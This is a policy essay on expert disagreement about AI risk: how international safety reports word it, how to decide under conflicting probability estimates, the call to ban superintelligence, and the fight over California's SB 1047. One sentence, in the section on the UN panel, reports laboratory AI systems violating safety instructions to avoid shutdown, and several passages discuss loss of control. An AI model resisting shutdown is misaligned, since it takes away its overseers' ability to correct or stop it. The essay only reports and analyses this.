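The chair appoints a writing group to draft the text and senior advisers to guide it. Governments nominate the members of an Expert Advisory Panel, who comment on drafts. The chair decides when panel members cannot agree, and has the final say on the scope, the choice of writers and the wording. A panel member who still objects can have the objection noted in a footnote or an appendix, but writers do not have this option under the rules.

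The rules also require the writers to state where experts agree, and where and why they disagree, but forbid policy recommendations. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), an interim version by Bengio and 74 other experts, says that policymakers must decide for themselves how to balance opportunities against risks and how cautious to be about ambiguous risks. The ban probably also makes it easier for governments with opposing policies to take part. A drawback is that an official can accept every finding and still support or oppose almost any bill.

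Only one panel member, Ireland's nominee Ciarán Seoighe, recorded a dissent in the interim version. Seoighe thought the tone was excessively negative and could make policymakers think the outlook was bleak whatever they did. Seoighe also asked for more on human rights and on effects on education and democracy. Neither objection was to a particular finding. The lack of other dissents is weak evidence of agreement, because the text already listed the experts' disagreements. The January 2025 edition, by 96 experts, has no appendix of differing views.

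The press reported the interim version as showing no consensus. That was accurate about future risks, since the report concludes that experts disagree on how likely the worst ones are and when they might occur. But the report also recorded a broad consensus that AI had progressed rapidly on many tasks, and another that existing systems could not cause a loss of control.

### How the wording changed

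The table compares how the interim version, the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* and the 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues describe three risks:

| Risk | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Experts disagree about how plausible it is, when it might happen and how hard it would be to mitigate | Some experts think it implausible in the next several years, some think it likely, and some think it has a modest likelihood but deserves attention because it would be so severe | Some experts think it implausible, and others think it likely enough to deserve attention because it would be so severe |
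| Job losses | Many economists expect new jobs and demand to offset the losses, possibly completely | Many economists expect them to offset the losses partly, or potentially completely | Economists disagree, with some expecting new jobs to offset the losses and others arguing that employment and wages could fall significantly |
| Biological weapons | There is no strong evidence that current systems pose this risk | One company has raised its rating of the risk from its best model from "low" to "medium" | Several developers have added safeguards because they could not rule out that new models would help novices |

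The 2026 report no longer separately lists the experts who think loss of control is likely, and it drops the reference to the next several years. This does not show that the most worried experts changed their minds. None of these passages gives the share of experts who hold each view, so "some" could mean a tenth of them or half.

The wording on jobs changed more. In the first two versions, "many economists" offered some reassurance, while in the third, economists simply disagree. New data published in the meantime were mixed. Studies in the United States and Denmark found no link between an occupation's exposure to AI and overall employment, while several others found falling employment among early-career workers in the most exposed occupations. Bengio and colleagues attribute the dispute partly to different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than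 people, and whether new kinds of work will appear. More data on current employment can only partly test those assumptions.

The passages on biological weapons followed the evidence most closely. In 2024 the available studies did not clearly show that AI helped an attacker more than the internet did. By 2025 one system had sometimes outperformed experts with internet access at writing plans for producing such weapons. Researchers can already run such tests, and the writers can report the results whatever they think about the risk of human extinction. Researchers have no comparable test of whether humanity would lose control of a system that does not exist yet.

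The 2026 edition also narrows its focus to emerging risks, which scientists understand least, and drops the separate sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Someone who reads only that edition could therefore think experts are more divided about AI in general than they are.

### The UN panel's preliminary report

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and Bengio chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the panel's mandate is to document scientific consensus and disagreement, and to inform policy without prescribing it.

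The panel's report represents "a broad consensus among its members", but the panel does not expect any member to endorse every point. This lets the 40 members publish a text without giving each of them a veto, but an official who relies on a particular claim cannot tell how many members doubted it.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had proposed a different procedure, in which an advisory council could amend the wording by a two-thirds vote, with dissenting opinions noted. The initiative thought this would encourage political support. Votes would show how divided the council was, but would also let a majority rewrite what the scientists had drafted.

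The UN panel's executive summary includes little of the expert disagreement that the panel's mandate covers. The panel warns that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous AI are lacking, and that systems in laboratories have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. It does not mention in the summary that experts disagree widely about how likely a loss of control is. An official who read only this summary would think the field more united than a reader of the safety report would.

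The panel cites a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among US workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations, and Danish data that show almost no effect. It treats the difference as evidence that the same technology has different results under different institutions. But the US figure covers only young workers, while the Danish data cover a broader group. Bengio and colleagues report that research on overall US employment also found no effect, so age may explain part of the difference.

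Agreement between the two reports is only partial confirmation of the first, because at least five of the UN panel's members, including Bengio, had contributed to the 2025 safety report.

### Three statements of the evidence dilemma

Both projects describe an evidence dilemma, but the UN panel mentions only the danger of delay. The 2025 safety report says that early measures may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting may leave society unprepared or even make it impossible to reduce the risk. The 2026 edition warns more strongly about acting early, because ineffective rules can become entrenched. The UN panel writes that policymakers need evidence, but that by the time they have it "it might be too late", which reads as an argument for haste rather than a choice between two kinds of mistake.

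The 2025 International AI Safety Report describes two ways to make the choice easier. One is to agree in advance on protective measures that take effect when new evidence of a risk appears, which leaves a model on the market until someone finds a reason for concern. The other is to require developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model, which places the burden of uncertainty on them.

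Experts have not agreed on the trigger that the first approach needs. Bengio and colleagues say it is still difficult to judge when a model is likely enough to undermine human control to justify mandatory measures. They add that different abilities may interact in poorly understood ways, so it could be hard to tell whether a model had crossed even an agreed threshold.

The UN panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It recommends harder and more realistic tests, better tools for inspecting models' internals, and continued monitoring after release. But it notes that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. This supports Casper and colleagues' point that officials may have to require disclosure before they can get the evidence.

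### Governments that withheld support

The United States took part in the *International AI Safety Report* at first, and an official from the US Commerce Department was still on its advisory panel in July 2025. The 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues lists nominees from 29 nations, down from 30, and Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to back it. It is unclear whether the US government objected to the content or was withdrawing from international AI work in general.

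The United States also opposed the UN panel. In February 2026, the General Assembly approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Two of the members are nevertheless American.

On 25 June 2026, six days before the UN panel published its report, US Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg presented a declaration on AI. According to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026), he said governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" instead of restriction, and urged partnerships among free-market economies. The US government's public arguments were not mainly about unsettled science, and resolving every scientific question about AI risk would not have answered Helberg's argument.

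American policy had already shifted away from AI risk with the change of administration. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, contrasts two vice presidents' speeches at AI summits. In 2023 Kamala Harris said the US priority was to address the full range of AI risks, including threats to humanity as a whole. In Paris in February 2025, JD Vance said, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety". Yet the first full safety report, which Bengio's team had published in time for that summit, contained more evidence of cyber and biological risks than the interim version.

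This is only one country, but many of the leading developers are based there. Governments that accept the same reports may still disagree about international rules. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to oversight within the UN and the United States as rejecting global controls.

### Shared facts and changed positions

UN Secretary-General António Guterres presented the panel's work as a reason to act. At the launch, he said, "We can no longer say we did not know", and told governments not to wait (UN News, 2026). The call to act was his own conclusion, since the panel may not prescribe policy.

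Governments met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with the report as a common starting point. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) calls the meeting a dialogue of 193 states. The panel's next annual report will inform a second meeting in New York in May 2027, according to Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded.

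*Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* (Hallas, 2026) reported in September that Germany, Canada and 18 other countries had called for a global body to oversee AI, and that the United States had not joined them.

The call for an oversight body came after the panel's report, but the countries behind it may have wanted one already. Hallas notes that their proposal echoed one by the AI company Anthropic. It is also hard to trace any law to either report. Bengio and colleagues write that a few governments have begun to turn voluntary risk management into legal requirements, but they do not claim credit for this.

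There is no obvious example of a government that opposed a rule because the science was unsettled, then supported it after reading one of the reports. Such a change would be clearer evidence of the reports' influence. Nobody seems to have measured what officials believed before and after reading them.

The contributors themselves do not seem to have converged much. In both 2024 and 2025 they wrote that they still disagreed on several questions, "minor and major". Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser to both versions, and Sayash Kapoor helped write the second. Three months after the second version appeared, the two published their sceptical essay, "AI as Normal Technology". They could help describe the evidence without adopting Bengio's view of what it implied.

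A shared description is still useful because an official who claims, for example, that AI cannot help with hacking is contradicting a document that experts from dozens of countries helped write.

### The chair, the delay and the cautious wording

One criticism of both projects is that Bengio leads them while holding strong views on AI risk. In 2023 he put the chance of catastrophe at 20%. The chair of the safety report picks the writers and settles disputes over wording, so the chair's bias could affect the text even if every writer was honest. Seoighe's complaint about the tone is some evidence of such bias.

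On the other hand, Bengio involved sceptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor in the work, and the governments' nominees saw a near-final draft. The 2026 edition also gives less prominence than its predecessor to experts who think loss of control is likely, which is not a change a biased chair would be expected to make. The choice of subject is harder to defend against the charge of bias, because the safety report is designed to cover risks and leaves out most of AI's benefits. The UN panel, which has a second chair, covers both risks and benefits.

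The reports also go out of date, which is a more serious problem. The 2025 edition was finished on 5 December 2024. Before it appeared, OpenAI announced that a model called o3 had done well on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, including Bengio, had recently thought out of reach. Bengio added a note reminding readers that AI had advanced since the experts wrote their risk assessments.

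The 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025. Its writers report that the length of tasks AI agents can complete has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and the UN panel gives a range of four to seven months for certain software tasks. If a new edition appeared in February 2027, the evidence in the old one would by then be 14 months old. At those rates, agents would be able to complete tasks between four and eleven times as long as the ones it described:

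2^(14/7) = 4 and 2^(14/4) ≈ 11

The United Nations says its panel plans to reduce the delay by publishing thematic briefs between its regular assessments. The delay matters more for some uses than others. An official who wants to know whether current models can help write malware needs recent tests, but the case for reporting incidents does not change every few months.

Critics also suspect that large groups agree only on wording too weak for anyone to reject. The International AI Safety Report 2025, for instance, said that AI progress in the coming months and years could be anything "from slow to extremely rapid", which almost no outcome could contradict. But neither project requires unanimity. Bengio can overrule objections to the safety report, and UN panel members do not have to endorse every sentence. The vagueness may instead reflect how widely experts' expectations differ.

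The writers could still be more precise about that range. Bommasani notes that the UN's climate panel ties its terms for uncertainty to numerical scales. A single term would not work well for AI catastrophe, because the two sides of the 2023 adversarial collaboration ended so far apart that any figure in between would represent neither side's view. A chart of the contributors' individual estimates would be more informative. The 2026 edition takes a step towards this by including forecasts of AI's capabilities, which its writers developed with the Forecasting Research Institute.

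### Bommasani's proposal for NeurIPS

Bommasani, who helped write the 2024 and 2025 versions of the safety report, argues that people expect the wrong thing of it. Researchers generate evidence, others synthesise it by collecting and comparing the results, and experts then work from that evidence towards general agreement, or scientific consensus. Bommasani considers the report the best synthesis available for AI policy, but thinks no established body forms consensus.

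The International AI Safety Report could synthesise the evidence on loss of control, for example, just by reporting that some experts find the scenario implausible and others do not. Forming a consensus would require bringing those experts together repeatedly, finding out which evidence they interpret differently, and looking for a statement they could all accept. Bommasani doubts that the report's team could also do this, since the existing work already occupies more than a hundred people for many months.

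The proposal is for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference, to do it instead. More than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024, so it could include far more researchers than an appointed panel. Bommasani also thinks policymakers would trust the conference because of its reputation, and that the AI summits are too political for this role. The process would borrow from the climate panel, whose authors meet repeatedly and try to reach agreement by argument rather than voting. When they can't agree, they describe the competing interpretations. Bommasani suggests starting with small pilots.

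One difficulty is that AI companies help fund NeurIPS and employ many of its attendees, so they would have an interest in any statement about regulation. Bommasani thinks the conference could handle this the way it handles reviewers' conflicts of interest. But a reviewer with a conflict can leave one paper to someone else, whereas a statement on regulation could affect every AI company at once. Another difficulty is that machine-learning researchers are not necessarily experts on employment or law, which many policy questions depend on.

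Bommasani wrote the paper before the UN panel was formed, and added a note that the panel's function was still unclear. The panel has since claimed a broad consensus among its members, which goes beyond synthesis. But agreement on a text among 40 people does not show what thousands of other researchers think.

Bommasani accepts that researchers will not agree on everything. Most respondents to Field's survey had published at NeurIPS. A majority agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but respondents were divided over whether people could keep advanced AI under control. A NeurIPS process might therefore produce a widely supported call for more safety research without agreement on how large the danger is.

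## When disagreement over probabilities justifies waiting

None of these exercises brought experts close to agreement on the chance of catastrophe, so an official who waits for agreement may wait a long time. Whether waiting is sensible depends more on how much of a burden the proposed rule would impose and how soon better evidence will arrive than on how far apart the experts are.

### Which rules the dispute can decide

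Consider an illustrative example with invented costs. The 2023 adversarial collaboration ended with median estimates of 0.12% among the sceptics and 20% among the concerned. Suppose a measure would cut the risk by a tenth, whatever the risk is, and officials value the loss from a catastrophe at $1,000 trillion. The most they should pay for the measure is:

0.12% × 0.1 × $1,000 trillion = $120 billion

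20% × 0.1 × $1,000 trillion = $20 trillion

The disagreement over probabilities matters only for measures that cost between $120 billion and $20 trillion. Cheaper measures are worth adopting on both estimates, and more expensive ones on neither. For example, a reporting rule that costs $1 billion is worth adopting on both estimates, while a pause in AI development that costs $5 trillion is worth adopting only on the higher one.

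A reporting rule would probably cut the risk by much less than a tenth, but a small cut would be enough to justify it. On the sceptics' estimate, the risk carries an expected loss of $1.2 trillion, so a $1 billion rule pays for itself if it removes one part in 1,200 of the risk. Someone who accepts these figures can still oppose the rule by arguing that it would do nothing or would cost far more than $1 billion, but the disagreement over whether the risk is 0.12% or 20% is not a reason to oppose it.

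The value of the loss is at least as debatable as the probabilities. A loss of $1,000 trillion is $125,000 for each of 8 billion people, with nothing included for future generations. At $10 million a life, which is close to what US regulators use, the loss would be $80,000 trillion, and the $5 trillion pause would pass a cost-benefit test even at a probability of 0.12%.

### Why averaging does not settle it

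An official could try to avoid choosing between the experts by combining their estimates. The arithmetic mean of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%. At that risk the pause is worth $10 trillion, so it passes.

Another common method is the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, which gives about 0.0012 for the sceptics and 0.25 for the concerned. The official multiplies the two, takes the square root, and turns the result back into a probability:

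√(0.0012 × 0.25) ≈ 0.0173

0.0173 ÷ 1.0173 ≈ 1.7%

At 1.7% the pause is worth only $1.7 trillion, and it fails.

Very low estimates affect the geometric mean much more than the arithmetic mean. If the sceptics lowered their figure a hundredfold, to 0.0012%, the arithmetic mean would stay at about 10%, but the geometric mean would fall to 0.17%. The arithmetic mean makes sense for an official who thinks one side is right, does not know which, and wants to know the expected loss. The geometric mean makes more sense if both sides have weighed all the evidence and each is probably partly right. The official therefore needs a view about why the experts disagree before choosing a formula, and the experts themselves do not agree on the reasons.

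Giving one side more weight does not help much either. With a weighted arithmetic mean, the pause passes if the concerned group gets at least a quarter of the weight, so the official has to decide whom to believe. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' track records gave little guidance on this.

Elkin and Pettigrew (2024), in *Opinion Pooling*, conclude that no single method of combining probabilities suits every occasion. One alternative they discuss is to keep the whole range of estimates, here 0.12% to 20%, and act only on terms that every member of the group accepts. In their example, Stan and Lisa are a couple buying a used car. Stan would pay $9,999 and Lisa only $6,000. If they split the difference at $8,000, Lisa expects a loss, so under this rule they would not buy at that price.

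A government that applied the rule to AI would approve the $1 billion reporting requirement and leave the $5 trillion pause undecided. But it cannot avoid the choice about a pause the way a couple can walk away from a car. If it suspends judgement, development continues, just as it would if the government had accepted the sceptics' estimate.

### When waiting pays

Waiting is justified when the expected gain from making a better choice later exceeds the expected loss from delay. Economists study such choices as "real options". *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how companies adopt AI, explains that a firm should generally require more than a positive expected return before making an investment it cannot undo, because waiting lets it see how things turn out.

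Suppose an official thinks the sceptics and the concerned are equally likely to be right about the risk, and is considering the $5 trillion pause. The net benefits are:

| Choice | If the concerned are right | If the sceptics are right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause now | $15 trillion | −$4.88 trillion | $5.06 trillion |
| Learn who is right, then decide | $15 trillion, minus any loss from delay | 0 | $7.5 trillion, minus half of any loss from delay |

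Waiting lets the official avoid a needless pause, which makes it better by $2.44 trillion before counting the loss from delay. If the concerned are right, however, a later pause may prevent less of the risk. Waiting is still better as long as the delay reduces the pause's benefit by less than about 24%.

That result assumes the wait is certain to settle the dispute. If the chance is only 10%, the expected gain falls to $0.24 trillion, and waiting is worthwhile only if it loses less than about 2.4% of the benefit. If the danger were spread evenly over the years to 2100, waiting from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030 would lose about 5%, so the wait would need at least a 22% chance of settling the dispute to be worthwhile. That seems optimistic, because the best shared crux from 2023 was expected to close only about a twentieth of a typical pair's gap by 2030.

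The two sides would also disagree about the 5%, because they expect the danger at such different times.

Climate economists face a similar choice about cutting emissions before they know how sensitive the climate is. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) includes an exercise in which waiting can be best when researchers learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but acting early is better when learning is slow and a tipping point may come soon. The dispute over extinction looks more like the second case. But researchers can often find out within months what current models can do, so an official might reasonably wait for a test result before restricting a particular model.

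Irreversible harm counts against waiting, because nobody can correct the mistake after an extinction. But rules can also be hard to reverse. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) warn that regulatory regimes tend to last longer than people expect, and that governments are bad at predicting technology. One of their examples is a 1992 US law on home audio recording that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed.

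The case for waiting is stronger when a rule is harder to repeal. Suppose the $5 trillion is the cost of a five-year pause, but legislators could lift it after one year if evidence showed the sceptics were right. A needless pause would then cost about $1 trillion, and the gain from waiting would fall from $2.44 trillion to about $0.5 trillion. An expiry date could therefore provide much of the benefit of a delay, if legislators would let the rule expire.

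Governments can also spend money on learning without committing themselves. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* treats a limited trial as a third choice for companies, alongside full adoption and waiting. Winter and Bullock similarly say governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but build the expertise, information and legal powers to regulate later. Building these takes years, so a government that starts only when the danger is obvious will probably be too late.

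They go further and argue that governments should spend almost without limit on such preparation, even if the money for a given measure has a 95% chance of being wasted. This conclusion depends on their assumption that AI has a real chance of transforming society within ten years as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Even with preparation, officials would still have to decide when to use their new powers.

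### The objection to using probabilities at all

Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the probabilities these calculations start from. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they argue that there are only three known ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. A forecaster can point to similar past events, as car insurers do, or use a reliable theory, which helps with asteroids because physics connects the size of an impact to its effects. Otherwise the forecaster has to rely on personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think the published figures for AI extinction are guesses, because it has no useful precedents and no adequate theory.

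They also doubt that a track record could show whose guess to trust. If one forecaster always knew the true probability, and another was equally good but never gave a probability below 1%, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would get the better Brier score. A forecaster who says 1% when the true probability is one in a million would be practically impossible to identify this way.

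*A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, replies that stating beliefs as probabilities lets people see who consistently forecasts AI progress well. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for milestones such as test scores. The reply is weaker when applied to extinction, for the reason they give.

Their argument is partly about political legitimacy. They hold that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that a guess about extinction is such a belief. They also worry that if the imagined loss is large enough, even a tiny probability will justify almost anything. Pascal's wager has the same structure, since it holds that any chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. The jump from $1,000 trillion to $80,000 trillion above shows that the worry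 is reasonable.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that help across a range of estimates and are worthwhile even if the risk is negligible. In the example, this would limit governments to measures that pass at 0.12% or an even lower figure. One reader of the 2024 essay asked whether policies shouldn't also be good on balance if the risk is high. The same reader pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident in the essay's claim that restricting AI would increase it.

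In their later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish uncertainty that research can remove from uncertainty about how events will unfold. They consider catastrophic misalignment an example of the first kind, like the risk from the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the question.

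Waiting is often wise in cases like the asteroid YR4, where astronomers knew when it might arrive and which measurements would settle the matter. Nobody knows either of those things about AI. If the two camps stay divided whatever the evidence, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, officials have good reason to fund research but little reason to wait for expert consensus before acting.

### The precautionary argument and its costs

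In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the law professor Tokson replied to Narayanan and Kapoor a few weeks after their first essay. Tokson argues that governments have long acted on risks they could not measure precisely, including pandemics and climate change. Tokson also thinks people can estimate AI risk by multiplying the chances of each step towards catastrophe. Tokson's evidence is that existing systems already beat humans at some tasks and sometimes pursue the wrong goals, and that humans have driven many less capable species extinct.

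The multiplication is less helpful than it sounds, because the 2023 collaboration showed that the result depends heavily on whether catastrophe requires every step to fail or only one. Tokson says that a majority of AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more, but the median estimate among the 1,321 researchers surveyed in 2023 was 5%.

When a technology poses a serious but uncertain risk of catastrophe, Tokson recommends "maximin", which means choosing the policy with the best worst-case outcome. Its appeal is that officials do not need to agree on a probability. But maximin ignores both the probability of the worst case and every cost short of it, so officials using it would choose the same policy whether the risk were 20% or one in a billion, and whether the policy cost $5 trillion or $500 trillion.

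Judging policies strictly by their worst case would not support even the measure in the illustrative example. A policy that cuts the risk by a tenth leaves extinction possible, so the worst case is the same with or without it. Only a policy that ruled out catastrophe would do better, and restrictions have their own worst cases. Winter and Bullock point out that powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, and that if democracies restrict research, authoritarian states would almost certainly continue it. They also say that excessive regulation of nuclear power has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution.

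Tokson accepts that a rule might be unjustified if officials estimate that its costs outweigh its benefits. The European Union's version of the precautionary principle also compares the cost of regulating with the cost of not regulating. These milder versions are easier to defend, but they require the estimates that maximin was supposed to avoid.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues for a halt. It regards a 10% chance of extinction as unacceptable because society takes strict precautions, as in the nuclear industry, against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. By that standard, the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% would also call for strict precautions, because it is only about 80 times lower than 10%. But it would not necessarily call for a halt, since the usual response to the danger of a nuclear accident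 is to make the plant safer.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan accept some precaution, but they ask for a stronger justification when a rule targets harms that have not happened, restricts people who are not directly responsible for them, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They think restricting access to powerful models would help for only a few months, until others caught up. They would rather strengthen society's defences, for instance by screening orders for synthetic biology and testing the security of hospitals and power grids. These defences would work better against criminals who misuse AI than against a superhuman system that escapes control.

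They also concede that the US federal government had taken no concrete action even on measures both camps support, such as audits and transparency rules. They blame slow procedures and too many points at which a proposal can be blocked. If they are right, expert disagreement did not hold those measures back.

### Disagreement as a sign of an immature field

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the lack of consensus should make people more worried. In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say the disagreement shows that AI is an immature field. Immaturity is usually reassuring. For example, physicists who were still arguing about the basic properties of matter could not have built a nuclear bomb. But AI developers can make systems more powerful without understanding how they work inside. Yudkowsky and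 Soares compare this to physicists setting off larger and larger explosions while still arguing about basic principles.

They contrast AI with the Manhattan Project, whose scientists, they say, would nearly all have agreed that a global thermonuclear war risked a global catastrophe. The comparison is uneven because those scientists would have agreed about the consequences of a war, but might have disagreed widely about how likely one was. The AI dispute is partly about how likely the dangerous event is, which depends on companies and governments as well as on the AI systems.

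The argument does succeed against anyone who treats disagreement as evidence of safety. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that it does not prove their own view. It arguably also counts against their confidence, since people who don't understand a system should hesitate to predict that it will kill everyone.

### The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, a group of scientists and public figures called for a ban on developing superintelligence (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) says the ban should last until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The statement has more than 71,000 signatures. Yoshua Bengio, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon were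 among the first to sign.

The statement reverses the usual burden of proof by keeping a ban in place while experts disagree. When an official instead waits for consensus before regulating, development continues in the meantime. Real options reasoning can support the ban, because creating a superintelligence may be the decision that nobody can undo. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that 64% of Americans in a poll released by the institute thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree it is safe and controllable.

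The statement does not specify how many experts make a broad consensus or who counts as an expert. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that consensus is unlikely, the ban could be permanent. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. That is hard to reconcile with the word "prohibition", although the ban would be conditional.

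Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025) describes the debate that followed. The policy analyst Dean Ball objected to the condition, and said he would have stayed silent if the statement had simply opposed superintelligence for ever. He did not see how existing research could continue if developers had to prove safety first, and he feared that enforcement would need a global body with almost unchecked power. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people had rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that a ban on child labour is far easier to enforce.

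Mowshowitz, who signed, argued that any reasonable prohibition would hardly affect AI development for the next few years if, as many critics believe, superintelligence is not close. *An International Agreement*, which sets out how a prohibition might work, suggests otherwise. The proposed agreement would forbid training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations, and the existing model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that. It would also ban keeping more than 16 advanced AI chips together, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Its proponents acknowledge that it would mean giving up some useful AI and would impose costs on industry.

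If the loss is valued at $1,000 trillion, a worldwide ban that removed the whole risk would be worth $1.2 trillion on the sceptics' estimate and $200 trillion on the concerned group's. If the ban cost between $1.2 trillion and $200 trillion, the choice would depend on which estimate officials believed.

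## California's SB 1047 and the demand for evidence first

In 2024, California nearly enacted a law on catastrophic AI risk while experts still disagreed about how large the risk was. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047). The bill passed both chambers easily, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

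Companies, scientists and members of Congress wrote letters about the bill all summer. These are imperfect evidence of motive, because people who want to sway a governor may not give their real reasons. But the letters show how heavily opponents relied on the argument that the science was unsettled, and what their other arguments were.

### What the bill required

The bill covered AI models whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million, according to the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. Fortune (2024) reported that it also applied to companies that spent over $10 million on fine-tuning (further training of an existing model).

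SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm". Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* summarises this as mass casualties or incidents that do at least $500 million in damage. This threshold is far below an existential catastrophe, so someone who dismissed talk of human extinction could still have supported the bill.

SB 1047 would have required each developer to write a safety and security protocol covering how it would test for dangerous abilities and when it would shut a model down. Developers would also have had to publish the protocol and, before release, assess each model's capacity for critical harm, according to Inside Global Tech, a law-firm blog. From 2026, they would have had to hire an independent auditor every year, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. Other provisions would have protected whistleblowers, required incident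 reports and made cloud-computing companies verify their customers' identities.

Most of SB 1047 was process regulation, but it also included a substantive rule that barred developers from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. Governor Newsom had to sign or veto both kinds of rule together.

Legislators weakened the bill in August. They dropped a proposed Frontier Model Division and most of the state's powers to punish developers before any harm occurred, as Anthropic (2024) described in a letter to Newsom. They also removed the threat of perjury charges over safety statements.

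### The letters from Congress

Zoe Lofgren, who represented San Jose and was the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August that she saw "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or weapons created with advanced models, but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She also objected that the bill relied on guidance the federal standards agency had not yet written, and that nobody had standardised tests to confirm that a model could cause critical harm.

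Her first complaint was a fair description of 2024, and the interim International AI Safety Report had reached a similar view on biological weapons. But the bill largely targeted models more powerful than those already in use, and the absence of a disaster so far is weak evidence that those models would be safe. Her second complaint would have been valid even if every expert had agreed about the danger, because developers would still have lacked good tests.

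Lofgren also feared that developers would stop releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify, if they could be held liable for what others did with them. She warned that companies might leave California, and asked the legislature to put the bill aside for further study.

On 15 August Lofgren and seven other House Democrats from California urged Newsom to veto the bill. They wrote that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy", as Roll Call reports.

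Four days later, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told the speaker of the State Assembly that there was "significant disagreement within the AI safety field" about the field's scope, taxonomies and definitions. They concluded that there was no evidentiary basis for such a restrictive law "at this time". This is the clearest appeal to unsettled science in the letters, but the disagreement they cited was about how to define and classify the subject, not about the probability of catastrophe. They gave it one sentence, and much of the rest of the letter concerned open models, small firms, competition with China and the case for leaving the matter to Congress, which Lofgren had not made in her first letter.

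Although the two members objected to the lack of evidence, they supported the bill's whistleblower protections and called its new public reporting requirements "a positive change". These were among the provisions that would have produced more evidence.

### Companies and investors

Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI developers, sent Wiener 14 pages of objections on 2 August, before the amendments. The firm wrote mostly about start-ups, liability, vague wording and open models, and it argued that the bill violated the US Constitution by burdening trade between states. It raised evidence mainly in complaining that auditors had no standard measures of AI safety.

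Some of the firm's claims about cost were weak. It counted at least three existing models above 3 × 10²⁵ operations, but that was the bill's threshold for fine-tuning, while a newly trained model had to exceed 10²⁶. The firm was on better ground about the trend. At its own figure for growth in training compute, 4.1 times a year, models of that size would have closed the gap in about ten months:

ln(10 ÷ 3) ÷ ln(4.1) ≈ 0.85 years

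But to be covered, a model also had to cost more than $100 million to train. The firm said that even early-stage start-ups routinely spent that much, but its evidence was that many had raised that much from investors, not that they had spent it on training one model.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued that national security matters belong with the federal government and that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California (OpenAI, 2024). He did not dispute the evidence of risk. Wiener replied that the company had not criticised a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Kwon described three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported: one to back a federal safety institute, one to give researchers access to computing resources and one to fund AI education. None would have imposed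 safety duties like SB 1047's on developers.

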